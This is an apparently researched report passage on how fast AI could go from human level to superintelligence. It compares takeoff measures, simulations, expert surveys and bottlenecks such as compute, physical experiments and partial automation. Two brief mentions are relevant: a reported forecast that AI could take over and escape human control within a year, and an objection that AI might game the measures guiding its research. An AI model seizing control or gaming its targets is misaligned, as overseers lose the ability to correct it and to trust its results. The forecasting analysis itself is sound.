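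Christiano's test asks whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. This avoids judgements about AI's abilities, and the question would eventually be answerable from ordinary economic statistics.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to time and proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace at which people have improved batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics, spacecraft and similar technologies over the past 20 years. She supposes that AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace the fields would make in each calendar year after that.

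People who expect a fast takeoff think that a feedback loop in AI research will produce vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. They expect the new AI to then need only months, weeks or days to develop things like molecular nanotechnology, which would have taken people centuries. In the slow version, the feedback loop starts only when machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. Factories and laboratories therefore change visibly before AI can do all of science, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect neither, and think instead that AI will speed up research modestly or keep it going at its old pace.

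Cotra's measure explains why people who agree about the date of AGI can disagree about what is at stake. The first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on everyone else if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but not if it became a lead of nine months. She also warns that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version of AGI in mind. They therefore start measuring takeoff earlier, which makes the takeoff they forecast look longer.

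*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that came out of discussions at a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful safety work humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. Calendar time can be a poor guide to this, because even a short takeoff could leave room for a great deal of work if AI made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective. The post offers only what it calls anecdotal ways to measure that work, such as counting AI safety papers. A commenter added that nobody knows how much work is needed, so nobody could tell whether a given amount was enough.

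An invented history shows how far these measures can disagree:

- **January 2028:** AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks.
- **January 2031:** A company builds the first Automated Coder.
- **July 2031:** AI can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a skilled human.
- **October 2031:** AI becomes superintelligent.
- **2032 to 2035:** World output grows by 20% a year. Physical technology makes two years of progress in 2032, four in 2033 and eight in 2034.
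- **2037:** World output doubles within a single year for the first time.

Throughout, 1,000 people work on AI safety, and from July 2031 AI makes each of them 100 times as productive.

| Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human level to superintelligence | 3 months | Moderate on Bostrom's scale |
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 3.5 years | Slightly slower than Davidson forecast |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence | 9 months | Fast, if "fast" means under a year |
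| World output | Doubles in four years, and only later in one | Slow by Christiano's definition |
| Physical technology | 14 years of progress in three years | Slow compared with centuries in months |
| Safety work from human level to superintelligence | 25,000 researcher-years | Slow, since 1,000 unaided people would need 25 years |

More evidence would not reconcile these verdicts, because every fact in the history is already known. Which verdict matters depends on the decision. A government that wants to inspect human-level systems before anyone builds superintelligence has three months, while one that wants to retrain its workforce might have several years.

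### A simulation with the chips held fixed

Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion, by Davidson and Houlden, starts when AI takes over all the research at an AI company. It estimates how many years of progress, at the pace of recent years, would occur in the following year, which avoids having to choose an end point for takeoff.

The starting system can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so research labour rises 900-fold. It is weaker than a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers rather than the average one. The company's stock of chips stays fixed, so the estimate is too slow if the company would keep buying more. The company also never pauses to let people understand the results, test for safety or check the law, so the estimate is too fast if it would.

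The simulation has four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns parameter r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the number of times the pace doubles when research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. Five AI researchers put the speed-up of overall progress at between 2 and 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software normally accounts for half of all progress, it would have to speed up tenfold to produce that mean. When researchers instead estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the implied figure was 28. Davidson and Houlden got a figure of 21 from interviews about how much researchers would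 slow down with a tenth of the computing power.

Jones's growth model gives a 15-fold speedup. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking helps more than extra researchers because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work. The median of 8 is below all four estimates because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements. This correction is sensible, but all of these figures rest on guesses about a situation nobody has experienced.

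Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of r on Epoch AI's data on image-recognition systems, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. They then made five adjustments.

| Consideration | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
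| Researchers can't exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly cancel, but some are large enough to determine the outcome. The first doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Without that doubling, r would be about 0.9 even before the last reduction, and progress would slow from the start. An alternative estimate, which counts only improvements that let AI run on less compute, gives an r of 1 to 2, but it omits the two reductions for fixed hardware. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is simply the median divided and multiplied by three.

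The distance to the ceiling is the least certain input. AI training lags behind human learning by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, and software might surpass human learning by another 4 to 10. The distance is the sum of the two, and the second range is largely guesswork.

### The calculation by hand

Two rules produce the whole simulation:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

next r = last r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings to the ceiling)

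The exponent in the first rule is β − λα from the previous section, rewritten in terms of p and r. The second rule makes r fall evenly to zero at the ceiling, where more research no longer improves the software.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They define a doubling as any improvement as useful as twice as many AI researchers. An eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to 11.4 days. Suppose p is 0.3, r is 1.2 and the ceiling is 60 doublings away, a round number that makes r fall by 0.02 with each doubling. The exponent is then 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, and 2^−0.05 is 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days.

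| Doubling | r when it starts | Days it takes | Total days so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 |
| 2nd | 1.18 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 3rd | 1.16 | 10.7 | 33 |
| 4th | 1.14 | 10.4 | 43 |
| 11th | 1.00 | 9.3 | 111 |
| 21st | 0.80 | 11.6 | 212 |
| 30th | 0.62 | 24.3 | 365 |

Progress stops accelerating after ten doublings, when r has fallen from 1.2 to 1, a sixth of the way to zero. Because r falls by the same amount with each doubling, acceleration ends after a sixth of the doublings before the ceiling, however far away the ceiling is. If r started at 2.4 instead, acceleration would last for seven twelfths of them.

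Even at its fastest, software in this example improves only 22% faster than on the first day. It doubles 30 times in the year, compared with 32 times if every doubling had taken 11.4 days. Feedback therefore adds nothing over the year, and all of the gain comes from the initial speed-up. Thirty doublings would have taken 7.5 years at the old rate of four a year. They equal 3.75 years of overall progress, because software used to contribute only half of that progress.

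### Three years of progress in one, or ten

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from their ranges.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The hand calculation shows why the first row is so much more likely. A large initial speed-up is enough for three years of progress in one year, provided that returns don't collapse immediately. Ten years of progress in one takes 80 doublings, or one every 4.6 days. That usually requires r to stay above 1 for a long time and the ceiling to be more than ten orders of magnitude away. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one would require a new AI paradigm or about 30 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains.

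Two variants test the model's simplifications. In one, companies use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, which hardly changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before fully automating it, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute most of that increase to the more generous inputs they gave this variant, including a median r of 1.7. The ten-year figure therefore depends much more on the model's assumptions than the three-year figure does.

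For a sense of scale, AI went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three years, and from there to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in another three. Davidson and Houlden also use estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to illustrate six years of progress, which might turn 30,000 AIs that do research as well as top human experts into 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The AIs' lead over the top human expert would be about three times that expert's lead over a median one.

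Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI 2027 fits about ten years of progress into the 13 months between its superhuman coder and superintelligence. If getting from automated research to superintelligence takes about that much progress, their model gives roughly a 20% chance that software improvements alone would achieve it in about a year.

### The AI Futures Model's durations

The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027 instead estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. In the forecast, each doubling of that speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

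The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model is less aggressive. In its median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20% *longer* than the last. Taste alone produces acceleration in 38% of the simulations, and acceleration as sharp as AI 2027's in 17%. Most of the difference comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's simulation, this model also lets the company's stock of chips grow, so superintelligence can still arrive after the software loop has slowed.

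Lifland adjusted the model's results to allow for things it leaves out.

| Time from Automated Coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The adjustment is larger at three years mainly because AI could also automate chip design, chip production and much of the rest of the economy, which respond more slowly than software. Lifland added that a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo shifted his forecast in the same direction, though he trusts the model less on duration than on dates. Lifland still gives a 40% chance that takeoff lasts more than three years, measured from a starting point below human level.

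In August 2026 the group began to simulate the training runs that a company needs before it can use its software improvements. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also adjusted the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in two ways. He capped each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability, because automated chip-making would make very long takeoffs unlikely. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case the model omits other delays in real research, as it had omitted retraining.

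The November 2026 forecasts changed estimates of when takeoff would start more clearly than estimates of how long it would last. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. When they published on 10 November 2026, no Superhuman AI Researcher existed as far as they knew. Since a TED-AI could do everything a Superhuman AI Researcher can, their forecast implies at least the same odds that the gap between the two will be less than 14 months. Davidson's toy model, which they also used, gives superintelligence in about a year if software can keep accelerating on its own. But the new odds are for reaching TED-AI, which is less capable than ASI, so they don't directly replace Lifland's 30% and 60%.

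In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes the inference from faster AI research to a short takeoff. METR's assessment of Anthropic concerned only the automation of AI research, and Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long takeoff usually accept that AI will automate this research. They think the next step will be slow because AI needs data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about that. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter. The objection is sound, and it applies most strongly to forecasts that treat TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research.

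Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as Anthropic's polls suggest. If each researcher worked seven times as fast, by Tadepalli's calculation, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount rather than go back to an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, though that excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Even so, a takeoff model calibrated to present speed-ups could have a very different starting point depending on which of the two figures it used.

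Others have moved towards expecting a short takeoff. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then make so much progress in one year that AI would soon match the best experts in every field. Patel calls that level superintelligence, while the AI Futures Project would call it TED-AI.

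Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, whose essay gave "slow takeoff" its technical meaning, now sees a risk that AI will take over within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is about the loss of human control, which could come before or after any particular level of capability. It gives no duration for takeoff on the measures above, although it would be hard to reconcile with a takeoff lasting decades.

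### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

Long before anyone had measured automated research, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts about takeoff in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival, machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions.

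| Group | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

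The overall median of 75% is high largely because people at conferences on general AI, the most optimistic group, supplied over 40% of the replies. The most cited authors gave only a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years. The survey also set a lower bar for human-level AI than this report does, which lengthens the takeoff, because the AI only had to match a typical worker in most professions. The survey is good evidence that a two-year takeoff was a minority view at the time, but weak evidence about takeoff itself, since the respondents knew nothing of the systems that now do much of the research.

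### The case for days or weeks

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) drew on chess programs, economic growth and human evolution, and allowed for an explosion lasting anywhere from seconds to years. Its most distinctive argument is about evolution. Natural selection took a few million years to get from ape-like minds to human ones, mostly by enlarging and refining an existing kind of brain. The later improvements do not seem to have been much harder to find than the earlier ones, yet they led to science and industry. If natural selection could do that without foresight, an AI that is a capable engineer and can edit its own design might do it far faster.

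Thinking speed is another reason takeoff could be short. An AI researcher that thinks 30 times as fast as a person does a year's thinking in 12 days, and one that thinks 120 times as fast does it in three. If reaching superintelligence took only ideas and changes to code, a takeoff of weeks would not be surprising. Takeoff could also be that short if only one insight were missing, as in Ana's forecast.

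A takeoff lasting days or weeks looks unlikely with recent methods of improving AI. If superintelligence is ten years of progress away, reaching it in two weeks would require software to double every 4.2 hours. Even with the highest initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought, the first doubling takes almost three days, and a company would have to fit any new training runs into the same two weeks. But the model extrapolates smooth trends and leaves out radically new methods, so it can't rule them out. The case for a takeoff this fast depends on discovering a method to which the usual rates of progress don't apply.

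### The case for years or decades

A takeoff could last years if the software loop runs down early. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. In the hand calculation above, software reaches that point in about five weeks. Suppose nine of the ten orders of magnitude to superintelligence then remain, and effective compute grows by two orders of magnitude a year, twice its recent rate. The rest would take four and a half years, most of it spent waiting for chips and experiments. The slow takeoff Cotra describes is similar, except that growth speeds up again once machines can build the factories.

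If superintelligence is ten years of progress away at the recent pace, a 30-year takeoff would require progress to average a third of that pace, even though AI had taken over the research. Progress could slow that much if companies stopped increasing their spending on chips, or if skills outside software could be learned only from slow experiments in the physical world. Nobody has measured how far away superintelligence is, and takeoff could also last decades if the distance is much greater than ten years of progress.

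Cotra mentions sceptics who expect even less. They think AGI will only sustain economic growth of 2% a year for a while longer, or perhaps add half a percentage point. At 2% the economy doubles in 35 years, and at 2.5% it doubles in 28. But AI could become superintelligent without speeding up growth if regulation, habit or a shortage of machines kept people from using it, so a forecast of slow growth is not enough reason to doubt how capable AI will become.

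The table sets out what each of the main forecasts starts from, where it stops and what it takes for granted.

| Forecast | Start | Finish | Duration or odds | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 (medians) | The starting milestone is reached at some point |
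| Bostrom, 2014 | Human baseline | Strong superintelligence | Probably minutes to years | Improving AI doesn't become much harder |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI does 20% of cognitive tasks | AI does all of them | About 3 years | Progress is continuous |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 13 months | No growth in computing power |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI does all AI research | None; counts progress in the first year | 60% for 3 years of progress, 20% for 10 | Fixed chips, no pauses, smooth trends |
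| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated Coder | ASI | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 | Chips keep growing; AI also speeds up hardware |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, likely in 2027 | TED-AI | 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers | AI matches the best experts in every field | Soon after the start, and by 2030 | Automated research compresses many years of progress into one |

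## What could slow takeoff down?

Forecasts of a short takeoff assume that research will speed up sharply once AI does it and won't soon slow down again. People who doubt this usually point to something that intelligence alone can't supply. A company could have a million AI researchers and still lack the chips to test their ideas, need months to train a new model, or lack permission to run it.

### Computing power for experiments

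AI researchers learn what works mainly by trying it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product. If AI increases the number of researchers but not the number of chips, each researcher can run fewer experiments. How much this slows progress depends on how far researchers can compensate by thinking more, for example by choosing better experiments, running them at a smaller scale or stopping failures early.

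Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At an elasticity of zero, extra units of one input are useless without matching units of the other, like left shoes without right ones. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one replaces the other. A standard formula for the speed of research is

speed = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here C is computing power and L is research labour, both equal to 1 today, and the two halves give them equal weight. Suppose labour rises a hundredfold while the stock of chips stays the same. If thinking replaces experiments easily, with an elasticity of 2, then ρ is ½ and

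speed = (½ × 1 + ½ × 10)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

If thinking barely replaces experiments, with an elasticity of 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

speed = 1 ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 1 ÷ 0.505 ≈ 2

The same hundredfold increase in labour makes software improve 30 times as fast in one case and twice as fast in the other.

| Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | No limit |
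| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

If the elasticity is below 1, research has a maximum speed, no matter how many researchers there are. Erdil and Barnett rely on that maximum when they limit a software explosion to about one order of magnitude. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they accept that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But they think research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each about three- to fourfold a year. Since nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, they use an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing.

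A maximum speed also limits the total gain, because ideas get harder to find. A company that has reached the maximum can't compensate with more labour, so each doubling of its software takes longer than the last. Suppose its software starts out improving at five times the pace it did before automation. How long that advantage lasts depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.417, as in the earlier accelerating example, the company falls back to its old pace once its software has improved about 47-fold. If β is 0.625, that happens after about 13-fold. Both gains are slightly larger than Erdil and Barnett's, but far below the 11 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden take as their median distance to the software ceiling.

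Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, argues that the elasticity estimated from manufacturing is a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion. Economists estimate such elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The formula gives strange results when extrapolated that far. At an elasticity of 0.7, it implies that a company with today's researchers and a single abacus could speed up no more than fivefold by buying modern chips.

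The manufacturing studies also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers were asked what would happen if all their colleagues were as good as the best, and their median answer was that progress would be six times faster. Long-run estimates of the elasticity are also higher, because factories take years to reorganise around a new mix of workers and machines. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work within weeks.

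Davidson argues that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that more efficient software doesn't increase their number. Davidson replies that their number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow.

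That reply is good but not decisive, because the number of researchers and the total supply of computing power both rose steeply during the same decade. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite also gives some evidence that scale matters, with algorithmic progress in pretraining of about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. They use an extreme case to illustrate how better algorithms could stop helping without more compute. In it, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 10,000 adds nothing until the company can train on more chips. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs only because they expected the runs to keep growing,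 and with a fixed stock of chips they would look for other methods.

Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, research could go up to 32 times as fast, and the calculation above (with β at 0.417) allows software to improve about 4,000-fold before the pace falls back. Computing power would then limit the later part of an explosion more than the start. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. The simulation that Forethought published later that year assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which Davidson considers probably a bit too high. The simulation may therefore overestimate the chance of ten years' progress in one year.

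Direct measurement hasn't settled the matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and its two versions of the formula gave conflicting answers. A better test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but that is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

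METR's measurements of Anthropic suggest that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. On the same assumptions as before, this means that software is improving about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. That is above the maximum for an elasticity of 0.5 but well below the maximum for 0.7.

### How much each improvement has to give back

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine that includes Parker Whitfill, approach the question without a full theory of how labour and chips combine. They ask how much more productive research becomes when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and how large that gain must be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The threshold is

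gain needed per point = 1 ÷ (return to research × 6.5)

The return to research is the percentage by which AI algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The 6.5 comes from data on how the index rises with training compute, and it means that one more point takes about 15% more efficiency and, at a return of 1, about 15% more research effort. A model that is one point better must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

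One estimate is that each extra point in a model's score has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Sixteen gains of 9% compound to about a fourfold increase, which matches the uplift Anthropic's staff later reported.

The gap between 9% and the 15% threshold is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The fourfold uplift is probably too high, and it applies only to labour, so in the Cobb-Douglas case it only doubles research effort, an increase of 4.4% per point. On the other hand, one of the newer estimates in the same paper puts algorithmic efficiency gains at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the original 9%.

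In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, training chips and chips for experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Data could be a separate bottleneck, because more thinking doesn't automatically produce it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study he commissioned that compared the data and model designs used for pretraining from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in anything else, so Patel expects AI to be able to do them too.

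Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that AI can improve on without gaming them. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as prediction loss or how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. These might well be enough to guide research on learning algorithms, but they don't address the shortage Tadepalli has in mind, of facts that only a hospital or a chemistry laboratory can produce.

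### Delays that thinking can't shorten

Some steps take time even when everyone knows what to do. Inside AI companies, the main example is training runs, which are why Ord expects each round of improvement to have a minimum length. Delays outside the data centre are more varied. The programmer George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, describes some in his blog post *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). Making a chip takes three months, and shipping goods from China by sea takes three weeks. He also describes suppliers sending the wrong part and components failing after 20 minutes.

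Suppose a new chip takes 21 months to design and three to make. If AI designs it a hundred times as fast, the total falls from 24 months to 3.2, and even instant design would only bring it down to three. The first automated designers would therefore save almost all the time that faster design can save, and smarter successors could save much more only by finding a quicker way to make chips. Money can shorten some waits (air freight is faster than a ship), and more factories can make more chips at once, but neither gets an individual chip through the factory faster.

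Laboratory work adds a further complication, since researchers don't know in advance which experiment will succeed. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models discovery as a search through a pool of hypotheses, a fraction r of which are productive. An agent picks one and tests it. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it identifies the best hypothesis available; otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive one is

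β + (1 − β) × r

The intelligence multiplier is this chance for the smarter agent divided by the same chance for the other one. The smarter agent can expect its next success that many times sooner. Luuk gives a "regular" agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9.

| Productive hypotheses | Regular agent's chance | Superintelligent agent's chance | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 |
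| 10% | 19% | 91% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The multiplier shrinks when the task is easy because even a poor guesser soon finds something that works. When the task is hard, the multiplier approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, but can't exceed it. In Luuk's simulations, the superintelligent agent was 1.8 times as fast as the regular one when there were no dud hypotheses and 7.5 times as fast when three-quarters were duds. The multiplier rose because the regular agent got slower, while the superintelligent agent's time barely changed, from 12 steps to 13.

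Progress can therefore be slow despite a large multiplier. When each test took 100 units of time instead of one, to represent physical experiments, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

Luuk's argument that someone still has to run the experiments is sound, but the numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The limit of 9 comes from giving the regular agent a β of 0.1, and with a β of 0.009 the limit would be 100. In the model, intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests, so a smarter agent can't think of a better hypothesis, design a quicker test or learn more from the same result, although good scientists do all three. Luuk acknowledges that the model also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, the combination of earlier results into new inventions, and competition between developers.

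How much slow experiments would delay takeoff depends mainly on how many of the necessary experiments are physical. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast in purely digital fields, and much of AI research is digital. So slow experiments are more likely to delay new physical technology after superintelligence than to delay superintelligence itself.

### The last 5 per cent

Partial automation has a limit that is easy to calculate. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 95 days' worth of the work instantly. People still need five days for the rest, so the project goes 100 ÷ 5 = 20 times as fast. No improvement in the automated part can raise that number. In general, if AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people do,

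speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

| Share automated | AI ten times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

This could explain why earlier automation had only modest effects. Erdil and Barnett note that programming libraries, laboratory equipment and language models had already automated significant parts of research without dramatically accelerating science. They also reviewed 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist and judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

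The arithmetic assumes that every project needs the same steps in the same proportions. A company with abundant AI labour could choose projects that need fewer human days, or let AI do the remaining steps somewhat worse than a person would. The limit also rises steeply when nearly all the work is automated. Going from 95% to 99% automation raises it from 20 to 100.

AI research doesn't involve tissue samples, and judgement is the task most likely to be left to humans. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models. If that result carries over to the most important decisions, the share of the work left to humans is shrinking quickly. METR's rejected evaluations suggest it may not.

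Friction can slow even fully automated work. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* argues that more agents and more computing power bring more loss and repetition, so AI could be central to its own development without a fast takeoff. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that running many agents in parallel would greatly increase what AI can do. Davidson and Houlden's model already includes a large discount for duplicated work. At their median value for p, a million times as many researchers of the same ability would speed up software progress only 63-fold. Additional friction would slow takeoff further, but a 63-fold speed-up is already far more than a short takeoff needs.

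### Naam's case against an explosion

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam combined many of these doubts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He notes that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he sees no sign of a runaway acceleration. He still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.

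METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared less than six weeks later, and OpenAI's loss data came out later in November. Naam could not have known either result, but together they make it hard to argue that AI progress hasn't accelerated.

Naam's estimate of the loop's strength draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures of 9% and 15% imply that the loop needs to be less than twice as strong to reach the threshold. On their calibration, Naam's shortfall of 5 to 10 times means that each index point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort. METR's figures suggest that each point adds more than 1.5%. For software to improve 2.4 times as fast, research effort must have risen at least 2.4-fold. If that took 16 index points, each added 5.6%, and if it took 32, each added 2.8%. The loop would then need to be roughly three to five times stronger, so it would still be well short of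 the threshold but closer than Naam thought.

However, a doubling in speed doesn't show that the threshold is near. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes how fast AI is improving from whether each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Very productive researchers can cause rapid progress without self-amplification. Self-amplification can also begin before anyone notices an acceleration, so the lack of visible acceleration in September was already weak evidence for Naam's view.

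The timing of the new evidence is also a reason for caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market flotation, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR did its own analysis, so the timing doesn't justify dismissing its estimate, but the same measurement from companies with less to gain from the answer would be a useful check.

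### Slowing down on purpose

People can also choose to slow takeoff. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether developers should "pace the frontier", meaning deliberately slow or pause progress. A company can postpone a training run, as Anthropic did in November 2026, or limit how much research its models do unsupervised. Governments can require approval before a company trains or uses a new model.

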